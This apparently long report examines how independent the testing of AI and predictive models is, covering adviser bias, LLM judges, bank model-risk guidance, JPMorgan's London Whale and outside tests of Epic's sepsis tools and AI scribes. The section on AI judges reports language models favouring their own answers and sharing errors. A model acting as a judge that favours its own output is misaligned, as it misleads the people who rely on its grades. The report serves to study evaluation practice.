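The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a company. All four read the same information. After reporting to their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenters their own estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to $14 million, the value set by a panel of professors. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

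Some advisers earned a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of future business. These arrangements had no significant effect on the private estimates. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser earned a flat fee and the two sides still differed by about $5 million. Whether advisers had met their clients made no significant difference. The difference between the two sides is much better established than the lack of an effect from pay or friendship. Each combination of role and condition had only about nine advisers, so the experiments could easily have missed such an effect.

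A flat fee, then, does not make people impartial if they still see themselves as working for one side. This is consistent with the Gujarat results, because the reform there also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, and measuring pollution requires less judgement than valuing a company. Moore and colleagues conclude that ending partisan allegiances may be the only way to end the conflict of interest. They acknowledge that their advisers were playing roles and did not face lawsuits for a bad report. Real auditors can be sued, although that risk is distant compared with losing a client.

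AI testers make many such judgements, including which questions to ask, whether a half-right answer counts, and whether a failure is serious enough to report. They could make most of these decisions before seeing any results, and graders could mark answers without knowing which product gave them. Hiding the product's identity seems more promising, because the accountants benefited so little from forming their own view first.

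### AI models as judges

Testers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers. These AI judges earn no fees that could bias them, but researchers have found some that favour answers because of their position, length or tone. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over other models', as a particular threat to the validity of tests. It also reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or another model's can be enough to bias the verdict.

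Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measured self-preference of 0.52 for OpenAI's GPT-4, on a scale where 0 means no bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so such figures need careful interpretation. Distinguishing bias from a real difference in quality requires an outside standard, such as human verdicts or questions with known answers. Hiding which model wrote each answer helps only in part, because a model may still favour text that resembles what it would have written.

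*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, shows that using several judges from different companies may do little to cancel out these biases. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, their verdict was wrong 9% of the time.

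Errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same family than between two from different families, and a panel with one judge per family was equivalent to 1.93 votes. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Each had an error rate of about 32%, so that correlation implies Gemini was wrong on roughly 74% of the items Claude got wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

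Some of these errors may not be errors, since people often disagreed about the right answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Most of the evidence comes from classifying sentences. In a fourth test, which was closer to ordinary AI grading because the judges had to pick the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

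Kohli's judges are no longer among the strongest models, but the problem persists with stronger ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared small juries with their best single member on seven sets of graded answers. No jury clearly beat its best member on any set, even with more capable judges. The paper also examined 83 confident errors by Jev, a cheaper kind of judging model. In 82 of these cases, the median verdict of three language models matched Jev's wrong answer.

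A buyer can check for shared errors by having people grade a sample of the same answers and counting how often the AI judges are wrong together. This only works if the people agree on what a correct answer is. If they can't, agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that a product works.

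## Internal challenge functions: what they require and how they have performed

An internal challenge function works for the same company as the people whose models it criticises. The experiments on auditors give some reason to distrust that arrangement, since advisers tended to favour their own side even when their pay did not depend on it. American banks have long tried to make it work. They use models to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate losses, and their supervisors have issued guidance on checking those models since at least 2000.

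### The three conditions for effective challenge

For 15 years the main text was SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. It covered both errors in models and the use of sound models for things they were not built to do. Supervisors wanted banks to guard against both through effective challenge, which they said depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The current guidance keeps the idea but calls the three conditions independence, expertise and standing.

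Suppose a bank's lending division has built a model to approve small-business loans. The reviewers need enough expertise to see that five years of data from a boom are a poor guide to defaults in a recession. They need independence, which rules out anyone whose bonus depends on the number of loans. They also need enough authority that the lending division has to answer them. They need all three, because the division could ignore even an expert, independent reviewer who had no authority.

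Developers acting in good faith can still get a model wrong. Greg Kirczenow, who directs AI model risk management at the Canadian bank RBC, told the bank's AI research institute, RBC Borealis, that effective challenge is meant to check cognitive bias. Kirczenow thinks a second group of experts adds more value as models become more complex.

An internal team has better access to data and records than most outside testers, and it can stop a launch. Outside academics often find flaws after customers have come to depend on the product.

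### What validators examine

Supervisors divide validation into three components, which barely changed between 2011 and 2026.

A model is conceptually sound if its design, assumptions and data suit its intended use. Validators of the loan model would ask why the developers chose those five years and what evidence they had for each variable. The reasoning behind a machine-learning model can be hard to examine directly, so the current guidance also suggests comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affects the result.

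Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Bankers call it back-testing when the data come from a period not used to build the model. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default. If defaults are independent of one another, the chance of more than 30 is only about 1%, so 50 would be strong evidence of a problem. In a recession many borrowers default together, and validators then have to work out how much of the excess comes from errors in the model.

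Ongoing monitoring repeats these checks after launch, because customers, products and markets change. The 2011 guidance warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times. A model that badly underestimates recession losses can pass every comparison until a recession begins.

Banks also buy models, and often cannot see the code, the data or the method. Supervisors say the same principles apply to these products. A bank should learn what it can about the vendor's design, development data and results, have its own staff or an outside party validate the product, and keep comparing its output with real outcomes. The bank should also document and justify any changes it makes to the product.

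Vendor secrecy hinders outcomes analysis the least. The bank needs only the product's scores and the borrowers' repayment records, so it can test the product on old applications before buying it. But it has no repayment records for applicants it rejected, and recent loans may take years to default. Conceptual soundness is much harder to judge without the vendor's help, which depends largely on the bank's contract.

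### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick compared the two in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The main differences are these:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
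|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | Enough independence to stay objective, with rigour mattering more than organisational structure |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
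| Non-compliance | Examiners treated the guidance as an expectation | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance as such |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific provision | Out of scope |

Despite the change on non-compliance, supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". But an examiner who finds that a bank has not validated a model now has to explain why this endangers the bank, whereas before, the failure to validate was itself a departure from the guidance.

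Banks also have more freedom to decide which models need close attention. A bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial. This saves scarce reviewers for the models that matter, but it also gives the division that built a model a reason to call it immaterial. Banks may also use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, provided they pay more attention to its limitations, tell the people affected and consider controls such as restrictions on its use.

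The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models, such as conventional credit scores, remain covered. A bank therefore has more guidance for checking an old statistical model than an AI agent that deals with its customers.

### The argument over the lighter approach

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose, that small banks lack the resources of large ones, and that supervision should concentrate on the problems that cause banks to fail. Some evidence supports her first claim. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, notes that in 2025 the agency had to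 tell community banks that they did not need to validate their models every year.

The old validation methods also fit generative AI badly. Supervisors define a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, which validators can compare with outcomes. A chatbot's reply to a customer is not such an estimate, and the chatbot's vendor may update the underlying model without the bank's involvement.

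American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, accepts that the old framework suited language models poorly but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement. Under that framework, each model had an owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who should have caught it. The piece also expects examiners to keep asking how a bank challenges its AI systems, on general safety and soundness grounds. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks are still obliged to face the risks.

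The critics are persuasive on this point, because the three conditions for effective challenge do not depend on the technology. A bank can ask whether an AI agent's reviewers are expert, independent and influential even if nobody has settled how to test the agent. The Gujarat experiment also gives reason to doubt the new emphasis on rigour over structure, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when plants no longer chose and paid them. Those were outside auditors, but employees are probably at least as sensitive to who controls their pay.

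In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The consultancy CRA still described the request as planned on 9 July, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). By June examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examining AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

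The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which uses "super intelligence" for what the agency previously called artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026). Examiners are to look first at what would happen if a system failed, and more serious consequences may call for more independent validation. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The framework partly fills a gap left by the April guidance, which excludes most rules-based software from its definition of a model.

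The framework is still far from a new SR 11-7. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and that banks may adapt the independence of their reviews to the use. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to go further and has asked them to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

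### Two departments of one rating agency

Evidence on whether independence inside a company improves judgement is scarce, because companies rarely let outsiders compare two teams' work on the same cases. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) makes this comparison for one credit rating agency. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) are securities that pool many debts and divide the income into slices, or tranches, of differing risk. The agency's ratings division, which handled the business that brought in fees, assessed each CDO when it was new. A separate surveillance department, which had different financial incentives, monitored it afterwards.

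The ratings division made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department did. Griffin and Tang found that changes in the pooled debts, the time between the two reports, and the collapse of the CDO market in 2007 did not explain the difference. If the ratings division had followed the surveillance department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one top-rated tranche that failed the key criteria.

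CDOs that had received the more generous assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later, so Duflo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the surveillance team was more accurate. That reading is reasonable, but downgrades are not a fully independent measure of accuracy, because monitoring existing ratings is a surveillance department's job. The study also covers only one agency. Staff were not randomly assigned to the two departments, so the departments may have differed in more than their incentives.

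The surveillance department's better judgement did little to help investors. Yields on new CDOs did not reflect the difference between the two sets of assumptions, so investors received no extra return for the additional risk. An internal review protects customers only if the company changes the product in response or tells customers what the review found.

### The London Whale

An internal team at JPMorgan Chase had the power to reject models but approved a bad one, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The press called one of the office's traders the London Whale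 because the trades were so large.

The bank limited such risks using 95% value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed VaR above both the office's limit and the bank-wide limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit.

The office was already developing a new VaR model, which would produce lower figures. Its developer had never built a VaR model before and reported to someone senior on the trading side. The bank's Model Review Group had to approve the model, and the office pressed for a quick decision. The group approved it at the end of January. The office's VaR fell by about half overnight, so the office was back within its limit without having sold anything.

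In 2013, JPMorgan's own task force reported some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of this pressure and may have been more willing to overlook problems. The reviewers knew that staff copied figures by hand between the model's spreadsheets, and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the work. They missed a formula error. The developer had meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. This halved each relative change and made the portfolio look less volatile.

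The reviewers also accepted very limited back-testing, partly because the office lacked the older data needed for a fuller test. Back-testing can expose an error of this size quickly. If the old VaR was right and daily gains and losses followed a bell curve, losses would exceed a figure half as large on about one day in five, or about four times in 20 trading days on average. With a sound model, the chance of four or more such losses in that period would be less than 2%. The real case was less clear, because the portfolio was changing quickly and the developer believed that the old model overstated its risk. The bank went back to the old model in May and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

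Other internal warnings had no more effect. By early March, a different model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss. The office's chief market risk officer dismissed the figures as garbage. According to the Senate report, the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the group approved the model. On paper, the bank followed much of the guidance, with a specialist review team separate from the developer. But the people the team was supposed to check set its deadline, and their head reported directly to the chief executive. Though the record does not prove that the reviewers feared for their careers, they had reason to avoid delaying the model even without such fear. An employee who holds up a powerful colleague's project can expect to work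 with that colleague again, and may need their support for a promotion.

The exception for urgent business needs in the 2026 guidance would be risky in a case like this one. The office wanted the new model quickly because it was over its limit, so the urgency was a reason for suspicion. Restricting a model's use until validation is complete makes sense for a loan model, because the bank can make fewer loans. It is less obvious how to restrict a model whose output determines whether traders are within their limits. The safest course would have been to keep using the old model for the limits until the reviewers had finished.

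### How many buyers test what they buy

Most organisations that buy AI lack a review team comparable to a large bank's. The best survey evidence comes from American hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals got models from the supplier of their electronic record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

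Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they developed their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to larger health systems. This suggests that testing depends heavily on money and skilled staff. Patients at poorer, independent hospitals are therefore more likely to depend on the vendor's figures, even though these hospitals may differ most from the places where the vendor developed its product.

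The survey probably gives too favourable a picture of independent testing, because hospitals reported on themselves and could answer "yes" even if the testers were not independent of the people who chose the product. One hospital that answered "yes" may have compared a year of alarms with patients' diagnoses, while another may have had its project team look over a few weeks of results before launch. The Michigan researchers' test of Epic's sepsis tool was much more demanding than a review of that kind.

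Later figures are higher than Nong and colleagues'. A US health department brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Hospitals may well have begun to test more, but part of the increase may come from differences in what the two analyses counted as an evaluation.

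The available figures on AI agents cover governance in general rather than testing. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by American Banker, nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. A company can have a list of approved tools and a committee to maintain it without anyone having checked whether the tools work.

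## Hospital prediction tools tested against the vendor's own figures

Epic's sepsis tool is a good case for comparing a vendor's figures with outside tests, because researchers have tested two versions at more than a dozen hospitals and Epic has responded to criticism. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, plays a part in about a third of American hospital deaths. Early antibiotics can save lives, but the first signs are vague. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital sets its own alert threshold.

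### One correct alert in eight

The Michigan researchers who reported an AUROC of 0.63 in 2021, against Epic's 0.76 to 0.83, had examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They also counted the alerts that staff would get at a threshold of 6. For every 1,000 stays:

- about 66 patients had sepsis
- the model raised an alert for about 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis
- the model missed the other 44 patients with sepsis

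So about one alert in eight was correct. Only about five of those 22 patients did not receive antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to follow up some 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up. They would have had even more work if they rechecked a patient every time the score passed 6. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the researchers' estimate of 109 checks for each case of sepsis in the following four hours.

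Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients (the same five per 1,000) whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

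The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at 6 and would have missed more. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, although it also implies that a hospital could not expect Epic's figures from the model as delivered.

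Much of the gap probably comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave this explanation in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation). Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, while the Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that also used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure may well have been accurate, but it measured how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

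### Predictions that come too late

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis would order antibiotics, and the score would then rise. Even a correct prediction would be useless by that point, because the doctor had already ordered treatment. Researchers call this problem label leakage.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how a sepsis model's measured accuracy changed with the timing of the scores counted, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, but 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis. With only the scores from before the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. At the hospital's alert threshold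 of 6, the share of sepsis patients the model flagged fell from 79% to 38% and then to 20% across the same three measurements.

The last restriction makes such a difference because in 85% of stays with sepsis, doctors had begun tests or treatment before the patient met the definition. For an early-warning tool, 0.87 is the wrong figure because it includes scores from after the diagnosis. But 0.47 may be too low. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and half of the sepsis patients met the definition within about five hours, enough time for only 15 scores. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, so they had many more chances to get a high score by chance. The model also had less information in the early hours.

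### Why one hospital's result may not hold at another

The Michigan hospital is a large teaching center with very sick patients, so the model might do better elsewhere. Researchers tested this on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, its AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the lowest rates, 4% and 5%, it was 0.72. A higher rate of sepsis does not in itself lower the AUROC. The more likely explanation is that very sick patients resemble one another, whether or not they have sepsis.

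Those nine results come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the New York hospital group Northwell Health, combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. Epic's own figures came from documents that only its customers can open.

| Epic tool | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside tests |
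|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

All five averages are lower than Epic's figures, but the gap for the deterioration tool is negligible. A sixth tool, which predicts deaths in intensive care, scored 0.89 in its only outside test, against Epic's 0.90. Some of the larger gaps arose partly because researchers chose patients whose outcomes are harder to predict. The end-of-life tool scored 0.82 among older adults in general, but 0.71 and 0.73 among cancer patients. The readmission tool scored between 0.72 and 0.76 at three hospitals in North Carolina, but only 0.51 among patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital.

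The evidence against the first sepsis model is much stronger. Patel and colleagues had results from 11 sites, all below Epic's range. But the sites were not very diverse, since nine were from the nine-hospital study and the other two results came from Michigan. The pooled results also did not include the 2023 study that found 0.83.

Patel and colleagues report a heterogeneity of 99.7% for the sepsis results. This statistic, written *I*², estimates how much of the variation between sites reflects real differences and how much is chance. If τ is the spread of the sites' true scores and *s* is the typical sampling error,

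*I*² = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

An *I*² of 99.7% means that chance explains almost none of the variation, but it does not measure how large the differences are. Each site had tens of thousands of patients, so *s* was tiny, and even modest differences would have produced a high *I*². With only a few hundred patients per site, the same spread of true scores might have given an *I*² of about 75%.

The range of results is more useful to a buyer than the average, because a hospital wants to know what score the model would get there. Patel and colleagues' 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 describes only the uncertainty about the average. For a hospital similar to the 11 sites, a rough calculation from the sites' results puts the likely range at about 0.50 to 0.80. The model could be useless there or nearly as good as Epic said, and the hospital would have to run its own test to find out.

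### The second version

Epic told TechTarget that the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022, which uses a new definition of sepsis and lets hospitals retrain it on their own patients. The company said this version "was independently validated across four health systems".

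In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters after four health systems had tuned the new model to local data and switched to it. Wong and co-author Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so they had no obvious reason to favor the new version.

The new version scored AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had told the researchers that its own tests found 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results supported the vendor's figures. The new version also beat the old one, which scored 0.65 to 0.84. This is a fairer comparison than the one with Michigan's 0.63, because both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

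However, the results differed greatly among the four systems. To compare them, Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts (positive predictive value) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
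| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

For every 1,000 encounters, staff would get alerts for about 190 patients at Michigan, 25 of them with sepsis, and about 50 at MetroHealth, 11 of them with sepsis. These figures count each patient once, but the model keeps producing new scores, so Wong and colleagues also calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

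The bottom row of the table shows a limitation that the AUROC does not reflect. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of all cases.

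Epic's description of the study is technically accurate, because validation means testing, but many readers will take "independently validated" to mean that the product passed. Wong and colleagues concluded that the model had improved but that its performance varied widely between institutions. They advised hospitals to test it locally, silence repeated alerts and plan for false positives. Epic said that it gives customers similar advice about local testing, but the statement that TechTarget printed did not mention the false alarms.

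### How the method flatters the score

Clinicians in the four-system study could see the model's alerts, which is a weakness because the study's definition of sepsis required orders for a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and it could then be counted as correct partly because of those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

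Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis they had trained the model on, and 0.85 and 0.94 for two other definitions. These results again matched or exceeded Epic's own figures.

But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and those patients are fairly easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Dutta and colleagues also say that performance did not drop significantly when they counted only scores from before treatment. This is true for scores from before cultures or antibiotics were ordered. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often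 order when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop is hard to interpret because another measure, which gives more weight to correct alerts, improved.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, object to the usual practice of judging the model by each patient's highest score. They ran the new version silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the stay. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86, but it ignored any earlier false alarms for patients who later developed sepsis. Half of the patients without sepsis also left within five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

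They then tested whether each hourly score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one. Silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, as hospitals often do to limit interruptions to staff, reduced the AUROC to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have been correct. Wong and colleagues also recommend silencing, so this is a problem for their advice.

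The hour-by-hour result may be too pessimistic for hospitals that tune the model. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours. Tuning and study method could each explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so giving high scores to new arrivals, who develop most of the sepsis, did not improve the model's measured performance.

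### AI scribes

Generative AI products are harder to test this way because someone has to check the text they write for errors. Hospitals and clinics have adopted AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the province had approved 20 vendors of these products. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the auditor reviewed tests in which each product had transcribed two simulated consultations.

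According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), all 20 products had at least one problem. More than half recorded incorrect medical information, such as the wrong drug. Nine invented content, and six left something out. Two consultations are far too few to show how often a product makes mistakes.

The tests also didn't compare the AI notes with notes that doctors write themselves, which are not perfect either. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial at an outpatient clinic, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. They gave the AI notes an average of 37.1 out of 40 for overall quality and the doctors' notes 34.6. The doctors did slightly better on accuracy, scoring 4.83 out of 5 against 4.67, though with so few notes that difference could easily be chance.

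Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), called the Ontario findings old news. He said that the tests covered scribes from 2024, that the industry had known for years that scribes fabricated information, and that every serious deployment assumes a doctor will review the notes. Newer scribes may well be better, but if the industry already knew about these errors, buyers had more reason to ask for error rates. Ontario gave the accuracy of notes only 4% of the marks when it scored the bids, and a presence in the province up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, written by doctors for Healthy Debate, argues that the more important finding was that the province's purchasing agency relied on vendors' information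 about themselves without independent checks.

Review by a doctor is also a weaker safeguard when the consultation goes through an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial scribes in simulated visits where an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Of the ten mistakes that misreported the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language would have little chance of noticing them.

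Like the sepsis studies, the scribe tests reveal limitations that buyers could easily have missed, but they do not compare a vendor's published error rate with an independent one. Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries to hospitals, concerned an error rate the company had published.

### What hospital records cannot show

A retrospective study compares a model's scores with records of what happened to past patients. Researchers can study tens of thousands of patients cheaply and without risk, and measure how well the model ranks them and how many false alarms it raises. This can be enough to rule a product out, because alerts are unlikely to help anyone if the scores given before doctors act are no better than chance.

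A good result is harder to interpret, because patients benefit only if staff respond to an alert and treat them sooner than they otherwise would have. Who counts as a case also depends on the records. The definition in the four-system study excludes patients with sepsis whom nobody treated for infection, so an alert for one of them would be counted as a false alarm, even though such alerts would be the most valuable.

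Epic has cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its first model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the model improves outcomes. That study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues warn that staff who are more aware of sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, so the death rate among diagnosed patients could fall even if the alerts saved no one. Randomly assigning patients to care with or without alerts would deal with this problem.

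### Did outside testing improve the product?

After researchers found serious faults in the first model, Epic released a better one that dealt with several of their criticisms, but this does not prove that outside testing works. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. If so, the study's publication cannot have started the project, although it may have influenced the work over the following year. Epic might also have heard about the problems earlier from its customers.

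Epic's explanation for changing the definition is less convincing. The company said the current international definition of sepsis did not exist when it developed the first model. That may be true of the early work, but the definition came out in 2016, two years before Epic released the model in 2018.

Outside testing more clearly helps hospitals choosing between the two versions, since they now have good evidence that the second is better. Many have been slow to act on it. In May 2025, 125 healthcare organisations were using the first version and 78 the second, according to Epic figures that Dutta and colleagues report. By August, 95 had the second version, but more than 100 were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

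## Legal research tools and public leaderboards: tests that vendors can refuse or select

Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis models because they were already running them. AI legal research tools are harder for outsiders to test, because the vendor can refuse access or, in a voluntary benchmark, withdraw its score before publication.

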